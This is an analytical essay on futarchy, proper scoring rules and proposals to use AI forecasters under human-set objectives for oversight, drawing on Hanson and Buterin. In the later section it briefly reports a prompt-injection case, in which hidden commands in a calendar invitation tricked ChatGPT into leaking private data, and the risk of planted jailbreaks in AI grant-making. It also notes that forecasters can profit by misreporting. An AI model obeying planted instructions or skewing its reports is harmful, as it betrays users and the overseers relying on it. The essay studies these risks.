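# Futarchy as a Model for AI Oversight: Humans Set the Objectives, Forecasters Predict the Outcomes

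## What futarchy is and how conditional markets produce estimates

Futarchy is a proposed form of government in which voters choose the state's goals and betting markets decide which policies would achieve them. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposed it as a remedy for democracies that adopt bad policies even when someone knew better. A journal published a revised version of the paper in 2013. No nation has tried futarchy, but markets of the kind Hanson described do control some money, mostly in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that hold a common treasury under rules written as blockchain code. The investment firm Galaxy, in *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (2026), counted 22 DAOs whose decision markets govern a total of $50.5 million.

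One rule carries the whole proposal. Hanson, in *Futarchy*, a short manifesto, puts it this way: a proposal becomes law "when a betting market clearly estimates" that it "would increase expected national welfare". Voters act through elected representatives, who write a formal definition of national welfare and run the agencies that calculate it afterwards. The definition might start from gross domestic product (GDP) and take in lifespan, leisure, happiness or the state of the environment. Anyone willing to risk money can then bet on how high the number will be, with the policy and without it. No legislature votes on the policy itself. If W stands for measured welfare, N for the new policy and Q for the status quo, the policy passes when

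E[W|N] > E[W|Q],

where E[W|N] means the expected value of W given that N becomes law. The word "clearly" adds a margin, so that a flicker in prices cannot change the law. In one illustration Hanson requires a gap of at least twice the spread between buyers' and sellers' prices, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks.

### From a bet to a probability

In a prediction market, people trade assets whose payoffs depend on a future event. If an asset pays $1 when the event happens and nothing otherwise, a price of $0.30 amounts to a forecast of 30 per cent (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021, *Securities Based Decision Markets*).

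The assets come from a bank that takes no risk. In Hanson's example, D is a Democratic victory in the 2008 US presidential election. The bank accepts $1 and issues two assets, "pays $1 if D" and "pays $1 if not D". Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank will owe only the dollar it took in. The customer can keep one asset and sell the other.

Suppose the asset "pays $1 if D" sells for $0.70. A trader who thinks the Democrats have an 80 per cent chance of winning values it at $0.80, so she expects to make ten cents on each purchase, and her buying pushes the price up. A trader who puts the chance at 60 per cent expects to profit by selling, which pushes the price down. If the price settles at $0.70, then 70 per cent is a kind of consensus among people with money at stake. This interpretation is approximate because it assumes that a dollar is worth the same to traders whether the Democrats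 win or lose. Wang and Pfeiffer report that the literature does not treat such caveats as critical for typical applications.

The same method works for quantities. Let x be the Democrats' share of the vote. The bank can sell the pair "pays $x" and "pays $1 − x" for a dollar, again without risk, because the two payouts always add up to a dollar. The price of "pays $x" is an estimate of E[x], the expected vote share. x can be any quantity that fits on a scale from zero to one, including a welfare measure once officials have set its lowest and highest values.

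### Bets that count only under a condition

Choosing a policy requires two forecasts of national welfare, one for each course of action. Hanson gets them from called-off bets, which are trades that take effect only if a stated condition holds. Otherwise, both sides keep what they had.

Hanson's April 1996 web page *Policy Markets* gives an early example. People bet on whether the United States will go to war during the next presidential term, and every bet is void unless Bill Clinton wins re-election. A second market takes the same bets but voids them if Clinton wins. A trader in the first market can ignore every future in which Clinton loses, because she gets her money back in those futures. She therefore averages only over the futures in which he wins, which gives her the conditional probability of war if Clinton is re-elected. The difference between the two prices gives voters an estimate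 of whether war is more likely under Clinton.

The same page describes a way to avoid the paperwork of undoing trades. The bank splits each dollar into four assets, one for each combination of Clinton winning or losing with war or peace. Traders exchange "pays $1 if Clinton and war" for some fraction of "pays $1 if Clinton". If "Clinton and war" has a 10 per cent chance and Clinton has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the first asset is worth $0.10 and the second $0.50, so one unit of the first trades for a fifth of a unit of the second. That fifth is the probability of war given a Clinton victory. If Clinton loses, both assets are worthless, so neither trader gains or loses from the exchange, just as if it had been cancelled.

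Futarchy needs the version with a quantity in it. Traders exchange the asset "pays $W if N" for a fraction of the asset "pays $1 if N". The second pays a dollar whenever the policy passes, so its value is the probability of that, P(N). The first pays W in the same circumstances and nothing in any other, so its value is P(N) × E[W|N]. The fair fraction is the ratio of the two:

P(N) × E[W|N] ÷ P(N) = E[W|N].

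The chance of adoption cancels out of the ratio, so in principle the price does not depend on how likely the policy is to pass. If the policy has no chance of passing, both assets are worthless and the ratio is undefined. The estimate also includes whatever the policy's passing would reveal about the state of the world, so critics doubt that the gap between E[W|N] and E[W|Q] always measures the policy's own effect.

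Conditional prices of this sort existed before anyone tried to govern with them. Since 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets, an academic betting exchange, have run markets whose prices can be combined to give one party's expected vote share for each possible nominee of the other. Hanson reports that in 1996 these prices implied that Bob Dole, the eventual Republican nominee, was a weak opponent for Clinton, since at every point at least one other Republican had a higher expected vote share.

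Unlike the Iowa markets, a decision market is used to choose between actions. Wang and Pfeiffer define it as a set of conditional markets, one for each available action, combined with a rule for choosing an action based on their forecasts. The simplest rule is to always take the action with the best forecast. Futarchy uses the same rule, except that a new policy must beat the status quo by a clear margin.

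Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, illustrates the process in *An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014) with a proposal to bail out the banks. He imagines two tokens, one traded in a "yes" market and the other in a "no" market, that each pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP ten years later. Over two weeks the "yes" token averages $24.94 and the "no" token $26.20, so the government leaves the banks alone and all "yes" trades are reversed. After ten years, each "no" token pays out according to actual GDP, so a GDP of $27 trillion would bring its holder $27. Buterin writes that holders receive $26.20 per token, which is true only if the forecast proves exact.

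### A worked example

Suppose a welfare measure runs from 0 to 1. The market for a new policy has settled at 0.62, and the market for the status quo is at 0.58. Earlier, when the price in the new-policy market was 0.60, a trader bought 1,000 units there for $600. Her result depends on whether the policy passes and, if it does, on the welfare figure the agencies announce.

| What happens | What she receives | Gain or loss |
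|---|---|---|
| The policy passes and welfare comes out at 0.66 | $660 | +$60 |
| The policy passes and welfare comes out at 0.55 | $550 | −$50 |
| The policy fails, whatever welfare turns out to be | her $600 back | $0 |

Trading the split assets produces the same result. The trader gives the bank $1 and receives "pays $1 if N" and "pays $1 if not N". She trades 0.60 of the first asset for one "pays $W if N". If the policy passes and welfare is 0.66, she holds 0.40 + 0.66 = $1.06, a gain of six cents. If it fails, she gets her dollar back from "pays $1 if not N".

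The trader doesn't have to wait for the official figure. If she bought at 0.60, she can sell at 0.62 and lock in a profit of two cents a unit, which she receives if the policy passes. Being able to sell early matters when the measure takes years to arrive. The form of payment also matters then, because few people will leave cash tied up for decades without a return. Hanson would therefore settle the bets in shares of a broad index fund or in long-term inflation-indexed bonds.

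With prices at 0.62 and 0.58, the policy passes if the 0.04 gap is wide and steady enough to count as clear. If it passes, all trades in the status-quo market are cancelled. Nobody will ever learn whether 0.58 was a good estimate, because welfare without the policy is never observed. The trader earns her $60 for expecting welfare above 0.60 under the new policy. She would have earned the same amount if a worldwide boom had raised welfare and the policy had contributed nothing.

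### Scoring a single forecaster

A market needs people on both sides of a trade. When all the forecasts come from one source, such as a single AI system, there is no one to trade against, so the reward has to come from a formula that compares the forecast with the result. The formula must not reward exaggeration. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probability it believes. If the rule is strictly proper, any other report does worse on average.

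The usual example is the quadratic or Brier score. Let p be the reported probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

S(p, y) = −(p − y)².

If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, its expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is, so the forecaster can reduce only the first, which is smallest when p equals q. For a forecaster with a belief of 70 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, a forecaster with no skill who answers 50 per cent to everything also scores 0.25.

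If the penalty were the distance between p and y rather than its square, the rule would no longer reward honest reports. The same forecaster would lose 0.42 on average by reporting its true belief of 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1, so it would do best to round every belief to 0 or 1.

To forecast welfare W, the forecaster reports a number r and receives −(r − W)². The expected penalty is the squared distance between r and the forecaster's expected value of W, plus the variance of W, so the forecaster does best by reporting that expected value. If the report is scored only when the policy passes, it is an estimate of E[W|N], as the traders' price is. But Wang and Pfeiffer note that a forecaster whose reports also determine the choice can sometimes gain by misreporting, even under a proper scoring rule.

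Scoring rules and markets are closely related. Wang and Pfeiffer describe a mechanism of Hanson's in which a sponsor posts an estimate and anyone can replace it, receiving the new estimate's score minus the old one's. Suppose the policy passes and welfare comes out at 0.66. If the score is minus the squared error, moving the estimate from 0.60 to 0.62 raises it from −0.0036 to −0.0016, so the forecaster receives 0.0020. A forecaster who moved the estimate from 0.62 down to 0.58 would lose 0.0048. Trading against an automated market maker can reproduce these payoffs exactly. With only one participant, the mechanism is the same as paying a forecaster by score.

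An AI forecaster can be trained on its scores. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, showing it only information from before a cutoff date. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and training made the forecasts that scored better than the average of the eight more likely in future. Training with the quadratic score lowered the average penalty from 0.1861 to 0.1648 on 965 questions held back for testing. The event happened in 28.5 per cent of those questions, so always forecasting 28.5 per cent would have given an average penalty of about 0.204.

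Properness determines which report would be best, but training may still fall short of it. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with five strictly proper rules and got five forecasters with different errors. Training on the quadratic score gave the lowest Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability placed on what happened, gave probabilities that matched observed frequencies more closely. Small programming choices can matter too. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also trains forecasting agents on the quadratic score, notes that the logarithmic score is no longer exactly proper once programmers set a minimum probability.

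### From traders to AI forecasters

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define AI oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening in what it does, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it makes harm rarer and less severe. They add that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. That understanding is hard to gain when the system is better at the task than its overseers. Researchers call supervising such systems scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

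One way to apply futarchy to AI oversight is to replace the traders with an AI forecaster, and the voters and their representatives with human objective-setters. The forecaster estimates what would follow from each option but doesn't recommend one. The objective-setters decide what to measure and check the result afterwards. A rule fixed in advance turns the estimates into a decision. Suppose a hospital is considering an AI system for reading scans. Its board defines a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed diagnoses, needless treatment and waiting times. The forecaster estimates 0.62 with the system and 0.58 without it, and the rule determines whether a gap of 0.04 is enough to go ahead. A year later, the hospital's auditors calculate the measure, and the forecaster is scored on its estimate for the option the hospital chose.

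## The case for futarchy and Hanson's full design

Hanson's argument for futarchy rests on three assumptions, stated at the start of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* The first is that democracies fail largely because they do not gather information that somebody already has. The second is that speculative markets are the best known institution for gathering it. The third is that people can tell afterwards whether a nation became rich and happy or poor and miserable, so bets on how well it did can be settled.

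Hanson calls his approach engineering and does not claim to have proved that futarchy would work. He writes that an engineer will happily pursue an idea with a 5 per cent chance of success if success would pay thirty times the cost of trying. The evidence therefore only has to justify building a prototype, not adopting futarchy as a form of government.

### What voters don't know

Hanson begins with surveys in which only 29 per cent of US adults could name their congressman and 24 per cent could identify the First Amendment. He argues that this ignorance need not produce bad policy. Random mistakes cancel out in a large electorate, and a small informed minority can swing an election. Voters who simply punish incumbents when their own lives get worse don't need to understand policy, though real voters seem not to vote so selfishly.

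Hanson's argument depends more on mistakes that don't cancel out. Economists worry less than the public about foreign aid and corporate downsizing, and more about slow productivity growth. Toxicologists see lower risks in chemicals than the public does. Educated people's views tend to be closer to the experts', and differences in age, income or ideology don't explain this. Hanson concludes that the experts know something the public doesn't. Yet on tariffs and immigration, policy often stays closer to public opinion than to expert advice. He takes the huge differences in growth rates between countries, including democracies, as a sign of how much harm such failures may do.

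Hanson's argument is weakest where it attributes bad policy to missing information. He finds it hard to imagine nations adopting bad policies nearly as often if everyone knew they were bad. But a tariff can remain in place even when everyone knows its costs, if the industry it protects lobbies harder than the consumers who pay for it. Hanson replies that futarchy would still be worth having if it made such problems no worse, and that the welfare measure could adapt to them. A government that has to appease a powerful group could give extra weight to the outcomes the group favours. That might avoid conflict, but the definition of national welfare would then favour the group because it is powerful.

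In his manifesto, Hanson argues against simply putting experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the relevant experts. In a betting market, no one has a permanent role. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can bet against it, and people who overrate their own knowledge lose money until they stop.

### The record of betting markets

Hanson judges a market by whether it beats other institutions that forecast the same thing. Racetrack odds improve on the predictions of racing experts, and Florida orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts. Betting markets beat major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons (76 per cent) for US presidential elections. Markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official forecasts of printer sales 6 times out of 8.

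The Hewlett-Packard result is weak evidence, since a fair coin would come up heads at least six times in eight tosses about one time in seven. The election figure, which comes from research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, is also weaker than it looks. *Accuracy and Forecast Standard Error of Prediction Markets* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2003) covers only four presidential elections, so the hundreds of polls in the comparison share four outcomes and are not separate tests.

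In *Questions about Futarchy*, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected in 2005 that comparing polls with prediction markets is a little misleading, because a poll is a snapshot and not a forecast. Pollsters ask how people would vote today, while traders bet on the election day result. Berg and colleagues themselves call a poll a snapshot.

Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, put the objection to the test. They first repeated the raw comparison for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. The market price missed the incumbent party's vote share by 2.41 percentage points on average and the latest poll missed it by 4.46, and the market was closer on 75 per cent of days. Then they turned the polls into forecasts. For each of the 200 days before an election, they used polls from earlier elections, going back to 1952, to fit the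 equation

V = α + βP.

P is the incumbent party's share in that day's polls minus 50 per cent, and V is its final vote share minus 50 per cent. Two hundred days before the election, β was under 0.4, because early leads fade. With β at 0.4 and α at zero, a candidate polling at 60 per cent in spring should expect about 54 per cent in November.

After this correction, the polls beat the market in three of the five elections, and weekly poll averages did even better. The polls also beat the markets on the winner, rather than the margin, in all four elections. So the Iowa traders knew that early leads fade, but anyone could have learned this from past polls.

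A later paper offers more support for Hanson's case. *Markets vs. polls as election predictors* (Erikson and Wlezien, 2012) found that betting prices predicted presidential elections far better in the years before opinion polling existed than afterwards. Perhaps markets are most useful where the information isn't already easy to get. If so, the effects of a proposed law are a promising subject, since no pollster publishes a daily estimate of them. The gain seems small where good data and simple models exist. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues examined thousands of sporting and film events and found that markets had only a slight advantage over polls and statistical models.

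Hanson also explains how a crowd of biased people can produce a good price. Traders in an election market tended to expect their own candidate to win, but those who posted offers were much less biased on average than those who accepted them. They also invested twice as much and made a sixth as many errors, and their offers set the prices. Laboratory markets have worked with as few as four traders betting $4 over four minutes, but they can fail when the traders' private information is complicated and there are few assets to trade. Hanson concedes that no study had directly compared markets with academic-style institutions, the obvious rival for judging policy.

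Real markets have since grown enormously, though mostly not on questions of this kind. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) puts sport at roughly 90 per cent of trading on Kalshi, one of the two largest exchanges. Of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, it classes 6,797 as potentially useful. Their accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. Questions that would interest a health ministry have drawn little betting. Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid cases and vaccination attracted an average of $8,000 each.

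### Measuring welfare, and the argument from regressions

The easiest assumption to grant is that people can recognise a prosperous nation after the fact. Hanson observes that nobody could tell a random Ethiopian what to eat for lunch, yet it seems clear that Swedes are on average more satisfied with their lives than Ethiopians. This is because doubts about individuals tend to cancel out when averaged over millions of people.

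Telling Sweden from Ethiopia is much easier than telling Sweden with a new parking law from Sweden without it. But the bets pay out on total welfare, so the agencies only have to measure the nation's welfare afterwards, not the law's effect on it. Traders must estimate that effect in advance. If a policy is small, ordinary price movements can still swamp its effect on the market prices.

Hanson aims one of his arguments at economists. Suppose an economist recommends a policy because regressions, statistical studies of how outcomes vary with policies, suggest that it raises GDP. She has already accepted GDP as a good enough target. Now suppose a market also estimates the policy's effect on GDP. The traders can read the same regressions, and if the studies are convincing, the price will reflect them. If the price instead implies that the policy lowers GDP, the traders probably have good reasons,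 since they have money at stake. The market's estimate is then probably at least as accurate as a typical regression, so an economist who would act on the regression should be willing to act on the price.

The argument applies only to people who already give advice this way, and it works only if a market on the policy attracts traders who read the studies. An economist making a recommendation can also hold back when she sees that GDP would rise for a bad reason, such as a costly clean-up after an oil spill, whereas futarchy's rule would pass the policy anyway. Hanson's remedy is to replace GDP with a better measure. He concludes only that an economist who gives such advice should be willing to consider a government that relies more on market estimates.

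### A company, a central bank, a nation

Hanson would start with companies, which already have an outcome measure in their share price. Boards of directors tend to wait too long to fire a bad chief executive, who often chose them. Hanson imagines a company called OldTek with two extra markets in its shares. Trades in the "dump" market are void if the chief executive is still there at the end of the quarter, and trades in the "keep" market are void if he has gone. If, for 90 per cent of the quarter's last week, buyers in the "dump" market bid more than sellers in the "keep" market ask, the board must dismiss him within the next quarter. A junior employee who thinks the boss is ruining the firm can trade anonymously and make money if he is right. The boss can trade too, but only under his own name.

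Central banking comes next, because specialists there mostly agree on what they want and disagree about how to get it. The government would publish a formula for a good outcome, such as a weighted sum over the next forty quarters of

growth − unemployment − inflation − |change in the interest rate|.

The last term penalises abrupt changes of policy. Each week, traders would buy and sell an asset that pays according to this formula in three markets: one for raising the interest rate by a unit, one for lowering it and one for leaving it alone. If the price for raising or lowering stayed above the price for no change all week, the bank would make that change. Officials would publish the economic data they now receive in private, and monetary experts would have to persuade the traders instead of a committee.

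At the national level, Hanson calls his measure GDP+, meaning GDP with improvements. His simplest version is an average of the square root of GDP in each future period, discounted by a few per cent a year. The square root makes each extra dollar count for less as a nation gets richer. Applying it to groups of citizens separately also rewards equality. Two groups with a GDP of 100 each score 10 + 10 = 20, while groups with 196 and 4 have the same total GDP but score only 14 + 2 = 16. The measure could also include foreigners, and Hanson suggests a weight of 10 per cent for any person anywhere and 50 per cent for allies and likely immigrants.

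Elected representatives would build up GDP+ gradually. Anyone proposing a change to the definition would point to real or hypothetical choices that the new version gets right and the old one gets wrong. Opponents would point to choices where the old version does better, and the representatives would decide which mistakes to accept.

Ordinary politicians could reasonably do this job if values change more slowly than beliefs about the consequences of policies, and if value judgements take less expertise. Under those conditions, Hanson writes, the democratic part of government can be slower and less expert than it is today. He offers no evidence for either condition. Central banking fits both fairly well, since the public can prefer low unemployment without knowing what an interest rate does. The conditions matter a good deal for oversight with AI forecasters, where people who know less than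 the system would keep control of the objectives. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), Hanson adds that governments already work roughly like this, with politicians speaking for general goals and specialists in the agencies deciding how to pursue them, though futarchy would choose the specialists differently.

### The final design

Hanson's full design keeps all existing law in force and adds the market test as the fundamental rule for changing it. A proposal that passes the test still fails if a second market clearly predicts harm under a later definition of welfare. Each proposal specifies a short period in which it can pass, what people must do to comply, what happens if they don't, and which earlier policies it cancels.

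Proposers pay a fee, because traders can't study thousands of proposals at once. Hanson sets it at $100,000 for illustration, and the proposer gets back ten times that if the proposal passes, so it is worth proposing anything with more than a 10 per cent chance of passing. Gelman complained that the fee would shut a lot of people out. He also asked what would happen if two conflicting proposals both looked good. Hanson replied in a comment under Gelman's post that the first to reach the threshold would become law, and traders could then consider whether to replace it.

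In Hanson's illustration, a difference between prices is "clear" if it is at least twice the spread. With prices of 0.62 and 0.58, the gap is 0.04, so the policy passes if spreads are 0.01 (which requires a gap of 0.02) but fails if they are 0.03 (which requires 0.06). Markets with few traders usually have wider spreads, so the test is stricter where prices are less reliable.

A strict test would also block nearly every small improvement. Hanson gets around this by nesting policies inside more basic ones. A general policy for deciding on stadiums might visibly change national welfare, even though no single stadium will. A country could therefore use its national market to adopt a rule that a city builds any stadium forecast by a local market to raise regional welfare. A defence policy could similarly tie decisions to the chance of deterring or winning a war, and its markets could be secret.

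Futarchy can choose its own settings in the same way. The most basic rule might require a price difference to last a year, or charge $10 million for a proposal. Under that rule, traders could approve a looser one that requires only a week or $10,000. If a week proved too short, a new proposal at the basic level could change it to two. So Hanson can leave many details open, as long as the basic rule is cautious enough to be safe and works well enough for traders to identify a better one.

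Courts would interpret whatever a proposal left unclear and strike down policies that broke a bill of rights or tampered with the measurement of welfare. Legislators could also put rights into GDP+, with a large penalty for each violation. A big enough gain elsewhere could outweigh that penalty, but it couldn't override a constitutional ban.

### What Hanson has changed since 2013

Hanson made several revisions to the design after people began to try it. By 2024, MetaDAO, a blockchain organisation, and a foreign government's health organisation that Hanson would not name had both been making key decisions through such markets for about a year. He revisited the design in *Futarchy Details*, on his blog Overcoming Bias.

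Hanson now prefers to auction regular slots for proposals, say one a day or one a week, instead of charging a fixed fee. A successful proposer would receive a share of the policy's estimated value. He suggested 5 per cent in the 2023 interview and perhaps a third in 2024, starting lower to avoid overpaying for obvious ideas. If market prices implied that a policy was worth $900 million, the proposer would receive $45 million at 5 per cent or $300 million at a third. When asked whether proposers would load their bills with favours for themselves, he told Clearer Thinking that someone else could then earn money by proposing the same bill without them.

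The test for a clear difference between the two prices is now statistical. Analysts would fit a model to separate real price movements from noise, and a policy would pass only if the model showed with enough confidence that the gap was not due to chance. Hanson has also changed his mind about thin markets. In his original paper, he argued that a market with power over policy would attract plenty of money, because interested parties would try to move the price and others would profit by trading against them. He now worries that rules against selfish influence could drive away too many traders, and he would subsidise the markets with roughly a third of the value that the proposals add. He would also have the system randomly reject about 5 per cent of successful proposals to help ensure that the prices show a policy's effect, as he explains in *Decision Selection Bias*, also on Overcoming Bias.

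If everybody expects a good policy to pass soon anyway, the two prices differ only by the value of having it now rather than a little later, and that gap may be too small to count. Hanson's solution is to first propose a rule that bars the policy for many years if it fails this time. The prices then reflect the full difference between having the policy and going without it.

Hanson finds redistribution the hardest problem. Suppose an organisation with $100 of capital uses total investment over the next twenty years as its measure. Someone offers to invest $1 more in return for 60 per cent of the ownership. Unless the deal frightens off other investors, total investment rises, so the proposal passes and the existing owners lose most of what they had. Readers suggested using the share price or the owners' profits instead. He replied to one of them on Overcoming Bias that even the average return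 to recent owners allows some owners to gain at the expense of others. His best idea is a deeper, harder-to-change level of rules that forbids certain kinds of transfer in advance, but he isn't sure how to design it.

Hanson has also become more ambitious about the welfare measure. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, another Overcoming Bias post, he suggests putting perhaps 30 per cent of the weight on a "sacred" long-term goal that a collapsing civilisation could not reach, such as having a million people living in space, measured by the date this happens. In *Futarchy Futurism*, on the same blog, he predicts that futarchy will spread first among organisations whose outcome measures are simple, agreed and hard to sabotage. If it spreads widely, he expects arguments about facts to lose prestige and arguments about values to gain it.

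People may not enjoy having those arguments openly. Hanson told Clearer Thinking that futarchy's biggest weakness is that it makes hypocrisy harder. Voters may elect a mayor who promises to stamp out prostitution and be content when little changes. If the welfare measure penalises prostitution heavily, traders will approve harsh laws that actually reduce it, and voters who only wanted the promise may turn against the whole system. If Hanson is right about such voters, some bad policies survive because people prefer them to the results they say they want, and better information about consequences won't remove those policies.

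## The case for AI forecasters working to human objectives

Futarchy needs somebody to study every proposal, but on most proposals a trader could not win enough to pay for the work. The Covid markets on Kalshi were thin as a result. Hanson would fix this with subsidies, while Buterin expects AI to fix it more cheaply. In *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024), he reasons that no skilled person will analyse a question for a few hundred dollars of profit, but an AI can, so a market with only $10 of trading might still give a decent estimate. According to a summary on erdscribe, he wrote in a February 2026 post that decision markets are beautiful in theory but limited human attention has hampered them in practice, and that language models remove that limit.

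The other half of the case concerns people who must oversee systems that know more than they do. A hospital board can't follow an AI system's reasoning about radiology, but it can say what it wants from its radiology department and count the missed diagnoses a year later. If that is enough to keep the system working toward the board's objectives, overseers don't have to be cleverer than the systems they oversee.

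### A few hundred bits

Buterin makes this case in *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel* (February 2025). He starts from a familiar complaint about democracy: each voter has so little chance of changing the result that few think hard about their vote. He therefore proposes asking people for much less information, but of much higher quality. Humans might supply only a few hundred bits, which a committee could do by carefully answering a few hundred yes-or-no questions. The AIs would take those answers as their objective and make the very large number of decisions needed to pursue it.

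The simplest way to build this is to write the group's wishes into a language model's standing instructions and give the model control of the treasury. Buterin expects many groups to do this and thinks it will often work well enough. He objects to it for institutions meant to last, which need what he calls credible neutrality: their rules should not favour particular people or outcomes, should be open to inspection by anyone, should be simple, and should rarely change. A language model meets none of these requirements. Training gives it preferences about people and outcomes that nobody voted for. Publishing its weights, the numbers that training produces, doesn't show what it will do. It is far more complicated than any voting rule, and its users would want to replace it every few months as better models appeared.

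Buterin's alternative is to make the AIs players in a game with simple, fixed rules. In a futarchy, those rules cover only the metric, the conditional bets and how prices determine the decision. A trader can be one model, a group of models or a person using a model, and a better model can start trading without any change to the rules. Nobody has to trust a particular AI company, because a model that overrates its maker's products will lose money to more accurate traders.

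Buterin added a security argument in September 2025, after EdisonWatch co-founder Eito Miyamura showed that hidden commands in a calendar invitation could trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. Buterin concluded that if one AI hands out grants, applicants will plant a jailbreak, text that makes a model ignore its rules, plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can (Richardson, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*). He prefers what he calls info finance, an open market of models whose answers a human jury can check (Richardson, 2025; CryptoSlate, *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*).

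A market helps here only if the traders differ from one another. If nearly all of them run on the same two or three models, one hidden instruction could fool most of them at once. A trader that noticed the trick could profit by betting against the rest, but it would need enough money to move the price back.

Buterin's distrust of a single AI extends beyond treasuries. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) criticises a plan, defended by the writer Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded companies would race ahead of their rivals, make one very powerful AI as safe as they could, and release it at the last moment before the others caught up. Buterin argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and that any group convinced of its own goodness could justify the same race. He says he has only medium confidence in this view.

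His neutrality tests matter less to an organisation that can change supplier. A hospital board could use one AI forecaster, pay it by a proper scoring rule and drop it if its record is poor. The board would lose the protection of rival forecasters, but it wouldn't need to run a market.

### Is checking easier than predicting?

Buterin's scheme relies on answers being easier to check than to find. A sudoku is hard to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished grid. In futarchy, traders do the hard part by predicting how each plan will affect a metric years from now. Humans have the easier job of measuring the metric when that time comes.

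The comparison is fair as far as measurement goes. A forecaster who estimates 0.62 for the AI scan reader and 0.58 for the existing system has to imagine a year of patients under each, while the auditors only have to count what happened under one of them.

A sudoku player can check the grid before relying on it, but a hospital finds out that a forecast was bad only after acting on it for a year. That is too late for a single decision that nobody can reverse. Checking forecasts against outcomes therefore helps most when similar decisions recur, because the forecaster can build a record on small decisions before the hospital trusts it with large ones.

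Buterin also has people vote on the metric, as well as measure it, and amend it when it goes out of date or when someone starts gaming it. Deciding whether a rising number still means better care can be as hard as making the forecast. His claim that humans have the easier job is convincing for measuring the metric but much less so for choosing it.

### Distilled human judgement

Many decisions have no metric that anyone could measure later. Examples include how much credit each programmer deserves for a piece of software and whether a comment broke a forum's rules. For such questions, Buterin's essay offers a second mechanism, distilled human judgement.

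1. The organisers draw up all the questions that need answers, perhaps a million of them.
2. A human jury answers about 100, taking as much care as a court or a grants committee would.
3. Anyone can submit a complete list of answers to all million questions, using AI or any other method. Contestants don't know which questions the jury will answer.
4. The organisers compare the lists with the jury's answers and find the weighted combination of lists that fits best.
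5. That combination supplies the answers to every question, and its weights determine how much each contestant earns.

Jurors find it hard to say what percentage of the credit somebody deserves, so they compare two contributors at a time and say how many times more one deserves than the other. Let x(A) and x(B) be the credit that a list gives to A and B, and let r be the juror's answer for how many times as much B deserves. Buterin's scoring function adds up, over all the jury's comparisons,

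(log x(B) − log x(A) − log r)².

A lower total is better. Because of the logarithms, the formula measures errors as ratios. If the juror says that B deserves twice as much, a list that gives B three times as much and a list that gives B one and a third times as much get the same penalty, since each is off by a factor of 1.5.

Suppose one contestant's list gives A and B 0.2 each, and another's gives A 0.1 and B 0.3. A juror says that B deserves twice as much as A. With natural logarithms, the first list's penalty is about 0.48 and the second's is about 0.16. A mixture with one-third of its weight on the first list and two-thirds on the second gives A about 0.133 and B about 0.267. B then gets twice as much as A, as the juror said, so the penalty is zero. The first contestant receives one-third of the prize and the second receives two-thirds.

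Buterin ran a toy version that shared out credit for defeating Sauron, the villain of *The Lord of the Rings*. The best combination was 0.199 times the AI model Claude's list plus 0.801 times DeepSeek's, and it fitted the jury's answers better than either list alone. This is limited evidence that combining lists helps, because the weights were chosen using those same answers. The best mixture can never fit them worse than the better list does, since that list could be given a weight of 1 and the other 0. A real test would use jury answers that the organisers had held back when choosing the weights.

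Paying by weight means a contestant gains nothing by submitting the same list ten times, because ten copies improve the fit no more than one does and share the same total weight.

If a list of a million answers is badly wrong on 1 per cent of the questions, a random sample of 100 would miss all 10,000 bad answers about 37 per cent of the time. Buterin would let anyone challenge an answer that looks wrong and force the jury to rule on it. The challenger earns a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if it doesn't. The jury therefore spends more of its time on suspicious cases, such as a programmer who submits a lot of impressive-looking but useless code.

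Distilled human judgement differs from futarchy in what the AIs predict. Suppose a foundation wants to fund software projects. Under futarchy, it might measure success by the number of serious security failures over the next three years, and traders would estimate that number with and without each grant. Under distilled human judgement, the AIs estimate what a jury would say each project deserves. If the jury overrates famous projects, the best-scoring AI will overrate them by the same amount. A futarchy market would correct that mistake if fame didn't prevent security failures. But a jury can answer within days instead of years, and it could in principle answer any question put to the AIs, so any of their estimates could be checked.

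### Deep Funding

Deep Funding already uses Buterin's mechanism to divide grants among the open-source projects on which Ethereum depends. Buterin put up $200,000 for the first version, according to kronosapiens (2025), a blogger who analysed the jury's answers. The organisers planned to have 50 to 70 jurors compare a small share of about 4,300 software repositories and to have contestants' models weight all of them.

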